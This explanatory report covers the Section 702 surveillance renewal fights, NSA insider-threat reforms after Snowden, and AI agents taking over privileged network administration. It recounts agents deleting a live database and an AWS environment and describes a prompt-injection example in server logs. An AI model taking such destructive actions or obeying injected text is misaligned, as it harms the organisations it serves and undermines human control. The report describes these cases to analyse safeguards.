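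The published figures for 2024 and 2025 are less reliable and are best read as minimums. Just Security's *Truth behind Section 702 query statistics* argues that nobody knows the real totals because the FBI did not track all its searches in those years. The FBI did not count searches that agents ran through the filtering software that the FISA Court criticised in March 2025.

The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center also search Section 702 data for information about Americans. Together they reported using 7,724 search terms for this purpose in 2025, about twice as many as in 2023. The FBI receives data on only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations.

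### Violations and renewals

In June 2014, the House voted 293 to 123 to stop funding warrantless searches for information about Americans, but the final spending bill did not include the ban. The House passed a similar measure in 2015 and rejected one in 2016.

The NSA gave up part of the collection. Since 2011 its rules had barred analysts from searching for Americans in upstream data, which comes from internet cables. In October 2016 the government told the FISA Court that analysts had often broken this rule. The NSA could not find a reliable technical fix, so in April 2017 it stopped collecting messages that were only "about" a target, not to or from one. These messages were the most likely to involve people with no connection to a target. Congress let the NSA restart this collection after giving notice, then removed that option in 2024.

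In January 2018, Congress voted on renewing Section 702 for the first time since the disclosures. The House rejected a warrant requirement 233 to 183 and renewed the law 256 to 164. The Senate passed the renewal 65 to 34. The new law required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal investigations. The FBI obtained no such orders in the first years, although the FISA Court found searches that had required them.

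Court opinions published in 2023 described much wider misuse. The FBI had run more than 278,000 improper searches, including some for crime victims and for people it suspected of joining the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Agents had searched for 133 people arrested in connection with protests over the police killing of George Floyd. One analyst ran the names of 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate, only eight of whom had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search. FBI officials blamed confusion about the rules. That explanation is plausible for many of the searches, but it also means the FBI's training and supervision had failed for years.

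Congress had to decide again in April 2024 whether to renew Section 702. Donald Trump, then a candidate, urged Republicans to "KILL FISA", and 19 House Republicans blocked the first attempt to bring up the bill. Party leaders won most of them back by cutting the renewal from five years to two. An amendment requiring a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications then failed on a 212 to 212 tie, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favor and 86 Republicans and 126 Democrats against. The House passed the renewal by 273 to 147. The Senate rejected a narrower warrant rule by 50 to 42 and passed the bill by 60 to 34.

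The 2024 law tightened the rules on searching. FBI staff must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also bans most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

But the same law widened the collection by letting the government order help from almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries communications, apart from a few exceptions such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, asked Congress in testimony to reverse this expansion.

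### Should the FBI need a warrant?

Supporters of a warrant rule note that Section 702 requires no warrants because its targets are foreigners abroad. The FBI would need a judge's approval to get an American's emails directly from Google, but it can search the Section 702 data for the same person's messages to a target without asking a judge. The supporters add that internal rules have failed repeatedly, and that FBI staff were using the filtering tool whose searches went uncounted in August 2024, four months after Congress ordered closer supervision.

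Opponents reply that the government has already collected the messages lawfully and that a search collects nothing new. They also say that agents often have only a tip when they first search for someone. A tip rarely amounts to probable cause, and agents search to find out whether it is worth pursuing. A search can also clear someone, such as a woman in ODNI's example who has the same name as a terrorist and similar travel patterns. A potential victim of hacking or kidnapping may not be suspected of anything, so a judge could not issue an ordinary warrant.

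Most warrant proposals try to allow for searches meant to protect victims. The 2024 House amendment had exceptions for emergencies, for people who consent and for searches that use the technical signatures of known cyber threats. Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee proposed letting agents run any search without a judge's approval but requiring approval to read the messages it found. The FBI uses these searches less often to protect people than to investigate them. It estimated that 786 of its search terms in 2025 were mainly meant to protect the person concerned, while 3,934 were for people it was already investigating.

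The exceptions do less to address the argument about tips, because a warrant rule would still stop agents from reading some messages early in an investigation, when those messages might be most useful. Supporters of the rule accept this because they think the Constitution forbids the government from reading an American's private messages on a hunch.

The courts have not settled whether the FBI needs a warrant to search communications collected under Section 702. The FISA Court has repeatedly approved rules that allow these searches without one. But the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examines a case in which a federal judge in Brooklyn decided in December 2024 that the FBI had needed a warrant for some of its searches about Agron Hasbajrami, who had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. The judge still refused to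 exclude the evidence, because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

Official reviews also disagree. In 2023, three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wanted the FISA Court to approve searches for Americans' communications, and saw little evidence that the FBI's searches had been very valuable. The other two dissented. The board's 2026 staff report, issued when the only remaining member was a Republican, found the searches valuable. The change in membership probably explains much of the difference.

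According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the staff report found that the FBI had followed the latest rules 98.5 percent of the time, but raised the concern that agents had become reluctant to run proper searches. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) also found fewer violations. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) noted that this review covered only one year. Neither result rules out problems in searches that the FBI did not record.

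The argument that warrants would overwhelm the courts has become weaker. It was strong when the FBI ran millions of searches a year, but warrants for 7,413 search terms would be a much smaller burden, especially since several terms can belong to one person. They would still be a lot for the FISA Court, which approved individual surveillance or searches of about 606 targets in 2025.

### The lapse in June 2026

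The two-year renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. By then Trump was president again and wanted the law extended for 18 months without changes. The House rejected both that proposal and a five-year renewal, and Congress extended the law only to 30 April. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. The bill contained tougher criminal penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate did not take it up in time, so Congress passed a second short extension.

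The law then lost many Democratic votes because Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political ally, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats refused to support any extension while Pulte was in line for the job. Trump also said he would oppose an extension unless Congress paired it with an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension*. On 11 June the House voted on another short extension under a procedure that required two-thirds support. It failed 198 to 218, with only seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against, according to *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026). Representative Thomas Massie said those Republicans wanted a warrant rule.

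The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the 2008 law's transition rule, existing Section 702 orders, authorisations and directives stay in force after repeal until they expire. The FISA Court approved the latest certification on 17 March 2026 for one year, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

American companies must also keep handing over data. The transition rule preserves their protection from lawsuits, and the court can hold a company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. In 2008 the court ruled that orders to companies under an earlier surveillance law remained enforceable after that law expired. The Brennan Center, which opposes renewal without reforms, agrees that companies have to comply. Both sides could use the lapse to put pressure on Congress, so their agreement on this point suggests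 that warnings of an immediate blackout were wrong.

If Congress does nothing before March 2027, the government will generally need a court order for each target. To get one, it will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which many of the 349,823 targets may not be. In June the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and to draft an executive order if necessary.

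The transition rule also made the lapse easier to accept. Members of Congress who wanted a warrant requirement could refuse another extension without stopping any surveillance, and supporters of the law had nine months to try again to renew it.

Supporters of renewal turned to the annual defence bill after the November elections. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described the plan to Politico. Congress had used the defence bill in December 2023 to extend Section 702 by four months. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee when Democrats take control in January, wants to finish the renewal before then because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

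Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Mark Warner also favours renewal before January, while Ron Wyden opposes it without major reforms. On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill so that members could debate and vote on it properly. House and Senate negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still listed it as open on 4 December.

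### Why did the phone-records programme end instead?

In 2013 officials credited the phone records programme and Section 702 together with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities. Two groups with access to classified files then examined each programme on its own. One was President Obama's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, whose five members included a former deputy director of the CIA and a former White House counterterrorism chief. In December 2013 it reported that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that the government could readily have obtained the useful ones with ordinary orders. It also found that Section 702 had contributed in some degree to 53 of the 54 cases.

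The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reached similar conclusions in 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone-records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It found about 30 cases in which Section 702 surveillance had revealed previously unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 in which it had helped an existing investigation.

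Section 702 was more useful than the phone records in the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was using Section 702 to watch the email account of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan, and it intercepted a message from Zazi, in Colorado, about making explosives. The phone records later supplied a new number for one of Zazi's partners, but the FBI already knew about him.

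Both findings have drawn objections. Two board members thought that counting successes undervalued the phone records, because the records could also show that a suspect had no accomplices in the country. This objection looks weaker given the results of the smaller programme that replaced bulk collection. The board reported in 2020 that the replacement had cost $100 million over four years and given the FBI new information only twice. Critics of Section 702 note that the government might have obtained an individual order for the account in Pakistan, since it already suspected the user. That is reasonable for Zazi's contact, but individual orders would be slow for hundreds of thousands of accounts.

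The phone-records programme was also easier to give up, because the phone companies kept the records anyway and the NSA could still request what it needed.

The two programmes also had different legal bases. The phone-records programme depended on the secret interpretation of Section 215 that an appeals court rejected in 2015. Section 702 openly allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and several appeals courts have upheld convictions that relied on it. But the public could not tell from the 2008 text that agencies could search the collected communications for information about Americans. The NSA got permission to do this in 2011, which remained secret until The Guardian reported it in August 2013. The public statute therefore helps explain why the collection survived, but it gives much less support to the searches.

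Section 702 has probably also lasted partly because most of its targets are foreigners who cannot vote in American elections. Congress has fought mainly over Americans' messages, while the number of foreign targets has grown with little resistance. Even a warrant rule would protect only Americans. How much the targets' lack of a vote matters is unclear, since Congress might have kept a useful foreign intelligence programme anyway.

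Secrecy still makes officials' current claims hard to contest, although it did not save the phone-records programme, because the reviewers could see the classified evidence and reported that it was weak. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that losing it would "significantly impair U.S. security", according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). The briefing figure shows that analysts use the data often, but not how much they could have learned in other ways. It also does not measure the value of searching the data for Americans, which the Review Group wanted to allow only with a warrant or to prevent death or serious injury.

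## Did the NSA replace its system administrators with machines?

The NSA changed how it guarded its own files. In August 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, said it was cutting its system administrators by about 90 percent and giving much of their work to machines. No public source shows that it met this target, and Pentagon auditors reported in 2016 that the number of people with privileged access had grown since the agency was first able to count them.

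### The programmes ordered after Manning

Efforts to stop insiders from leaking began well before Snowden. In December 2010 the White House set up a task force to tighten access to classified information. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency that used classified networks to create an insider-threat programme to detect and stop staff who misused their access. Minimum standards for these programmes, issued in November 2012, included monitoring what people did on the networks. By then Snowden had been copying files in bulk for about four months.

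The NSA had bought monitoring software from a division of the defence company Raytheon. Firstpost's *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013) reports that officials told Reuters the agency had not installed the latest version at its Hawaii site because the network connection there was too slow to run it properly. Intelligence agencies had been slower than the Defense Department to install such software for the same reason, and congressional committees had complained about the delays.

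The software might not have caught Snowden anyway, because it was meant to spot unauthorised people opening or downloading data, though it might have flagged his searches of colleagues' drives. The officials were also describing the new building where he worked in 2013, but he took his files out through a computer in the old tunnel.

### Alexander's plan

In June 2013 Alexander told Congress that the NSA had about 1,000 system administrators around the world, most of them contractors. On 8 August he told a cybersecurity conference in New York that the agency was cutting their number by about 90 percent, though "not fast enough". A cut of that size would have left roughly 100.

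Alexander said the agency had used people to transfer data and secure networks, work that machines would probably do better. Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* reported that he gave few details beyond describing the replacement as a "thin virtual cloud structure". In such a system, employees' computers store very little, and the programs and files are on central servers. Administrators can update one master copy instead of repairing thousands of separate machines, and software can move files between servers on a schedule.

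Alexander said the change would make the networks faster and also more secure, because fewer people could betray them. Speed was the older reason. He said the agency had started on the plan before Snowden's leaks and had since given it a higher priority. An NSA spokeswoman told Reuters that the intelligence agencies had been working on more efficient computing for several years and that the leaks had forced them to speed up that work.

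The plan addressed a weakness, since it would automate the file transfers that had given Snowden cover. But replacing equipment had also helped him, because it let him get, without special approval, the computer he used to extract files.

### Who looks after the automation?

The security expert Bruce Schneier was scornful at first, asking in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013) whether any system administrator believed that 90 percent of the job could be automated, or that doing so would improve security. He argued that computer systems need trusted people to run them, and that an agency with so many computers would need thousands, some of whom would become whistleblowers.

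Some of his readers, who ran networks, thought he underestimated the technology. One cited a project in which engineers described a network of 42 workstations and seven routers in less than three pages, and software turned the description into about 200 pages of settings. Others pointed out that such software can usually run any command on every machine it manages, so whoever controls it has more power than an ordinary administrator. Cutting 1,000 administrators to 100 would make a leak less likely, but each remaining administrator might be able to take more.

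Two weeks later, Schneier was more favourable. He wrote in *Protecting Against Leakers* that the best defence is to limit the number of people an organisation has to trust, and that Alexander was doing this, "albeit too late". He added that administrators were a tiny part of the problem when millions of people held clearances. The two essays are compatible, because automation can greatly reduce the number of trusted people without eliminating them. The 90 percent figure was a guess about how far that reduction could go.

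Alexander also introduced two-person control, which requires a second authorised person to be present when an administrator works on highly classified systems. One person can then steal files only by deceiving or recruiting the other. Schneier warned that this can double staff costs, which makes it hard to combine with a 90 percent cut in administrators. If the remaining 100 administrators always worked in pairs, 50 teams would have to do all the work that could not be automated. The second person must also understand the commands well enough to notice a suspicious one.

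### What the auditors found

The agency grouped its reforms into a campaign called Secure-the-Net, which began in June 2013 and eventually included 40 measures. Alexander's office wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

Congress ordered the Pentagon's inspector general to check, which led to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The New York Times obtained the report through a lawsuit and published it in June 2017, as Kahn (2017) noted in *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms*. The auditors chose seven measures they thought mattered most for controlling privileged users and visited four sites: the Maryland headquarters, a centre in Texas, the Utah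 data centre and a research laboratory in North Carolina.

| Measure | Result by mid-2016 |
|---|---|
| Design a new model of system administration | Done. Administrators' rights now depended on their tasks |
| Count system administrators and remove rights they did not need | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
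| Make administrators prove their identity in two ways | Partly done. Some high-risk administrators were not covered |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effectively done |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively done |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data with discs and drives | Not effectively done |

FCW's *Watchdog* reported from this audit that the NSA had "culled" its system administrators, probably because the auditors accepted that the agency had removed rights from people who did not need them. But the auditors also found that the NSA had not reduced its overall number of privileged users, a broader group that includes network administrators as well as system administrators.

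### The missing baseline

To show that it had cut the number of privileged users, the NSA needed to know how many it had started with. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which it could no longer find when the auditors asked for it. In June 2013 it had given the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a total that it later could not support.

Between July and September 2013, the NSA took privileged access away from some users and required them to justify by email why they should get it back. Its deputy chief information officer said the choice of users was arbitrary. Other privileged users did not have to reapply. The agency then compared its new total of privileged users with its old estimate and reported the difference as a reduction.

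If an organisation guesses that it has 500 privileged users and then counts 400, it can report a 20 percent cut. But if the true number was always 400, nobody has lost access and the organisation has only corrected its estimate. The auditors said the NSA should have treated its new total as the starting point for a reduction. Instead, the number rose steadily once people began to reapply, and was still rising in May 2016. Censors removed the actual figures. The agency's records list the measure as complete in July 2013, when the reapplications had just begun.

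The same thing happened with data transfer agents, the staff authorised to move files on and off the network with removable discs and drives. The list of agents, also kept by hand, had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's leaks. In January 2014 the NSA made all of them reapply. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the number of agents, and declared the measure complete. The number of agents then grew for at least another year. The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the real aim had been to vet the agents, and the exercise may well have done that.

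Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology chief, said in late 2013 that the agency had cut the number of people with privileged access by 30 percent, according to SBS. He spoke just after the first round of reapplications, so his figure probably depends on the same weak baseline.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed the lack of a plan. NSA officials had not decided in advance how to tell whether a measure was finished, and they did not finish assessing the risks until April 2016. The agency replied that it had acted urgently in a crisis, that no set of measures could remove all the risk, and that its progress was "a good news story". The auditors agreed that the agency had reduced some risks. They chose the measures and sites they examined by judgement, not at random, so their results do not show how well the other 33 measures worked.

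US Customs and Border Protection has this problem too. An audit conducted from October 2024 to December 2025 found that the agency had trouble even identifying which of its accounts were privileged, FedScoop reported.

### Did the NSA ever reach 90 percent?

The NSA has not published a count of its system administrators since 2013, and no later public report or audit gives one. The rise in privileged users makes a 90 percent cut in administrators by 2016 unlikely, because they are a large part of that group. It does not quite rule one out, since the agency could have given privileged access to people with other job titles.

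The NSA did move to the cloud, and by 2018 it had put most of the intelligence it collects into a classified cloud that it runs for several agencies. In 2022 it confirmed a cloud contract with Amazon worth up to $10 billion. Machines have almost certainly taken over some of the work that its administrators did by hand in 2013. But such a contract also moves some of the remaining work to another company's staff, who need clearances too, so a fall in the number of NSA administrators would overstate how many had been replaced by machines.

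Later inspections suggest that the simpler protections were slow to arrive. Anderson had promised in 2013 that nobody, "from the director on down", would be able to do anything on the network unobserved. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) is almost entirely blacked out, but in one readable passage it recommends that the agency find all the desktop computers on its network and work out how to monitor the ones on which it was not tracking users. The recommendation came more than five years after Snowden obtained such a computer. According to a readable heading, the NSA carried out fewer random inspections at its entrances after one of the new measures than before it.

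The NSA's inspector general found that sites were not properly applying two-person control to data centres and equipment rooms or properly scanning removable media for viruses. ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019) quoted these findings from a report covering the six months to March 2019. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) repeated them almost word for word. The reports do not give the number of sites at fault, so they cannot show whether the problem was shrinking.

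### The leaks that followed

Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor, is the most embarrassing case for the NSA. FBI agents arrested him on 27 August 2016, two days before the Pentagon auditors issued their report. He had been taking secret papers and computer files home for about 20 years, and prosecutors said agents seized as much as 50 terabytes from him. He worked at the NSA until 2015, two years into Secure-the-Net. The agency reportedly learned of him from the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, whose researchers had received strange messages from his Twitter account. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defence information and received nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that he had shared the material with anyone.

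Martin took much of his collection before 2013, so his case is better evidence that the agency failed to discover old thefts than that its new measures failed to prevent later ones. But a former NSA employee told The Daily Beast that most of the agency's operators knew how to move anything from the classified networks to the internet, even without USB drives.

The monitoring did help identify Reality Winner, the contractor who mailed one report to The Intercept in May 2017. After a reporter showed the document to the government, the NSA checked its logs and found that six people had printed it. Of the six, only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The FBI arrested her in early June. The logs had not stopped her from printing the report or taking it out of the building, but they helped investigators identify her within days, whereas investigators never established exactly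 what Snowden took.

Jack Teixeira's case tests the government-wide programmes that Obama ordered in 2011. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, helped maintain the computer network at an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with a chat group on Discord. At first he typed out what he read, and later he photographed printed documents at home. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, aged 21, after the photographs spread to other sites.

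That December, the Air Force's inspector general reported that colleagues had repeatedly seen Teixeira looking at intelligence he did not need. Supervisors told him to stop, but some people who knew deliberately did not tell security officials everything. On night shifts he could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what the staff printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

As far as the public record shows, Teixeira did not need an administrator's special rights to get the documents. His clearance let him read them on JWICS, and he could remove them by printing them on an ordinary printer. Automation might still have made a difference, since he had the clearance and the unsupervised night shifts only because the unit needed people to look after its network. But automation would not have stopped an analyst in the same building from reading and printing the same documents.

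## Are AI systems taking over privileged administration early?

By late 2026, AI systems at some large organisations do much of the monitoring and diagnosis that administrators used to do, but a person still approves most changes that could do serious damage. The NSA's 2013 plan relied on ordinary automation, in which a script repeats fixed steps. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal based on what it finds, and carries them out with software tools, so it could take on work that nobody can script in advance.

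### The work, task by task

| Task | What AI agents do | Usual permission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collect logs and recent changes when an alarm goes off | Read only |
| Diagnosing faults | Suggest a likely cause and check it against logs and past incidents | Read only, though some go on to make repairs |
| Patching | Rank flaws by urgency and draft fixes. Scripts install most patches | A person approves the release |
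| Managing accounts | Find users whom the security rules miss and draft new rules | An administrator applies the change |
| Moving data | Little public evidence of regular use. Scheduled scripts do most of it | Whatever the agent's credentials allow |
| Restoring backups | Little public evidence of regular use. Software makes the copies | A person decides when to restore |

Ordinary automation still does much of the routine work. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the US military's networks, uses scripts to configure and patch its DODNet network. The agency says the scripts cut repetitive manual work by up to 40 percent. In March 2025, Microsoft announced an AI agent that looks for users and applications not covered by a company's access rules and proposes a correction, which an administrator can apply with one click.

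The evidence is thinnest for moving data, the task that gave Snowden his cover.

### Google's repair agent

The most detailed public account of AI in this kind of work is *AI in SRE*, a 2026 paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues about Google's own systems. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the job of keeping large online services running. It overlaps heavily with system administration, but Google's systems are more uniform and better recorded than most office networks, so they are an unusually easy place to start using AI.

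The paper ranks automation by what people still have to do:

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raises alarms | Investigate, decide and make the change |
| 1 | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Decide and make the change |
| 2 | Also makes the change | Approve it first |
| 3 | Decides and acts alone in specific, well-defined cases | Handle anything new |
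| 4 | Manages a whole incident, trying another repair if the first fails | Can still stop it |

Google's agent, AI Operator, works at level 3 for minor incidents and level 2 for critical operations. If a service starts failing in one data centre, for example, AI Operator reads the alert, runs several investigations at once and chooses a remedy, such as sending users' traffic elsewhere. It cannot carry out the remedy directly. A separate control program first simulates the change, confirms that it concerns an open incident and checks for conflicting work. If the risk seems high, an engineer must approve the change, even when the agent could normally act alone. AI Operator then waits to see whether the alert clears. If it can't find the cause, it passes its notes to a person.

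AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no success rate for it. The paper's figures for faster repairs come from two other tools, which only assist engineers. One suggests a probable cause and reduced the average time to stop an incident's effects by 10 percent. The other builds a dashboard for each incident and reduced that time by about 44 percent for the incidents it supports.

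The smaller figure is more reliable because Google ran a controlled comparison to get it. Google doesn't explain in the paper what it compared to get the larger figure, and the supported incidents may have been easier. Google also sells AI models and was describing its own system, so it had a reason to present the results favorably.

Google has automated some of an administrator's work with AI agents, but it does not let them use the standing credentials of the engineers who build them. Each agent has its own identity and receives only the access it needs, when it needs it. Otherwise, according to the paper, one mistaken instruction could bring down Google's services worldwide.

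### Why hand the work over, and why wait?

System administration suits language models partly because most of it is reading and writing text, such as logs, commands and settings. Many results are also easy to check, such as whether a server responds. When a fault happens at night, an agent can start work on it immediately. Google gives its alert tool about two minutes to gather the facts before an engineer sees them.

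Employers may also want fewer people with powerful accounts, as the NSA did in 2013. Military officials now talk more about speed than about reducing that number. Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programmes at DISA, wants to automate 75 to 80 percent of a network defender's daily work because adversaries are using AI too. But according to MeriTalk, he told a conference in June 2026 that the agency would still need at least as many people as it had.

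The most obvious reason to wait is that some mistakes are permanent. A cleared alert shows that a service is running again, but it doesn't show whether the agent damaged anyone's data.

Agents can also mistake hostile text for instructions. Suppose an attacker trying to log in to a server types "switch off the firewall" as the username. The server records the failed attempt. A script would simply copy the text, but an agent reading the log might obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Google's paper lists it among the risks. Hermann also worried that adversaries could poison or hijack a defensive AI system. He said the Defense Department was not ready to let such systems make decisions on their own at scale.

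Someone also has to answer for what an AI agent does. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, is responsible for defending SIPRNet, the network from which Manning copied her files. In September 2026 he said he would not let anyone release an agent on his networks without knowing what it was doing. His example was an agent that changes a setting and cuts off a soldier's radio during a firefight, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*.

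Stanton also said the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades. Old equipment with many exceptions makes the effects of a change hard to predict, for people as well as software. Being cut off from the internet is another obstacle. An isolated network can't connect to a model in a commercial data centre, so someone has to install the model, and enough computing power to run it, inside the network.

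These objections mostly concern agents that make changes, while the case for early handover is strongest for reading and diagnosis. Employers seem to have set about the right limits on what agents may do. They can extend those limits by making agents' actions reversible and their permissions narrow, which two companies had failed to do.

### PocketOS and Kiro

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*.

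The hosting company, Railway, explained how this was possible in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that worked for everything in the account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the software interface that the agent used deleted it immediately.

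When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what caused its behaviour, so the token and the missing delay are better evidence of what went wrong.

Accounts of the damage differ. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours and a recovery from a three-month-old backup that left significant gaps. Railway said it had recovered all the data. The two accounts may describe different stages of the incident, since the deletion also made Railway's newer backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by software.

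The other case was an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder.

Amazon blamed user error. It said someone had misconfigured a role, which gave an engineer more access than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

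Amazon is probably right that the permissions made the outage possible. But if the Financial Times's account is accurate, the agent also chose a drastic remedy that a careful engineer with the same access might have avoided. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, much as the NSA turned to two-person control after Snowden.

Human approval can fail too, even when an agent only gives advice. After an outage on Amazon's shopping site, the company said that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had based on an outdated internal wiki (Fortune, 2026).

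### AI on military and classified networks

The US military has put AI on its classified networks mainly to read and analyse information. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their systems on networks for Secret and more sensitive material. The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the purposes as combining data, understanding situations and supporting decisions, and does not mention system administration.

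Far more people use GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. About 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A senior official said the department would also extend the most advanced models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, which are among its most restricted networks and programmes.

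The Pentagon says staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, but the agents can probably do less than that number suggests. An official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) complained that the platform could not connect to other software or work inside an email inbox. Many of its agents may be little more than saved instructions for a chatbot.

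Army Cyber Command has come closer to giving agents an administrator's work. In April 2026 it set up a small task force to build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer and host analyst. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported that by August, 17 teams using agents were searching the Defense Department's network for threats every day. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) described how new agents practise in an isolated copy of the network before they work on the Army's part of it, where people check what they do.

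The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people still supervised all of this work. A board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do alone. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) also reports his claim that an agent finished in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. That speed may explain why the Army wants to loosen supervision, but the example involves analysis rather than changes to a network.

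A related Army effort, Project Griffin, is meant to produce agents that respond to attacks alongside a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*.

Another project is closer to Snowden's old job of moving documents to where the NSA could tag them. In October the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Classification helps determine who may read a document, so the system could influence access without an administrator's account.

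No US agency has publicly said that AI manages accounts, moves files or restores backups on a classified network. The NSA's silence proves little, since it would have no reason to announce this. Better evidence comes from Stanton, the general who defends SIPRNet, who described this kind of administration as still to come. He said in November that the Defense Department had to use agents to automate changes to its networks' settings, but could not do so until it made those networks simpler and more standard (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*).

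Insider-threat rules lag behind even the access that AI already has, since most of them define an insider as a person. In the memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) cited Manning and Snowden as examples of insiders with authorised access and argued that the government should treat AI models on sensitive networks as potential insiders too. They acknowledged that misbehaviour in laboratory tests does not show how a model will act in real use, but an agent, like a person, can also leak or delete something by mistake.

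### Is administration among the first jobs to go?

Nearly every office job now involves some AI, so using it does not make privileged administration one of the first jobs that AI systems are taking over. A reasonable test is whether, earlier than in most other office work, AI systems both do a large share of the job's ordinary tasks in many workplaces and are allowed to act without approval.

AI came into use in programming sooner than in administration. In a 2025 survby Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 84 percent of respondents used AI tools or planned to. But 76 percent did not plan to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, the part of their work closest to administration, though that share may well have fallen since. Google's paper describes the same order. AI is producing code so quickly that engineers can no longer review every line or run the resulting systems by hand,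 so Google is automating operations to keep up.

Programmers can also give an agent more freedom at less risk, because it can work on a separate copy of the code, and tests or reviewers can catch many errors before customers see them. An administrator's agent often has to work on the live system.

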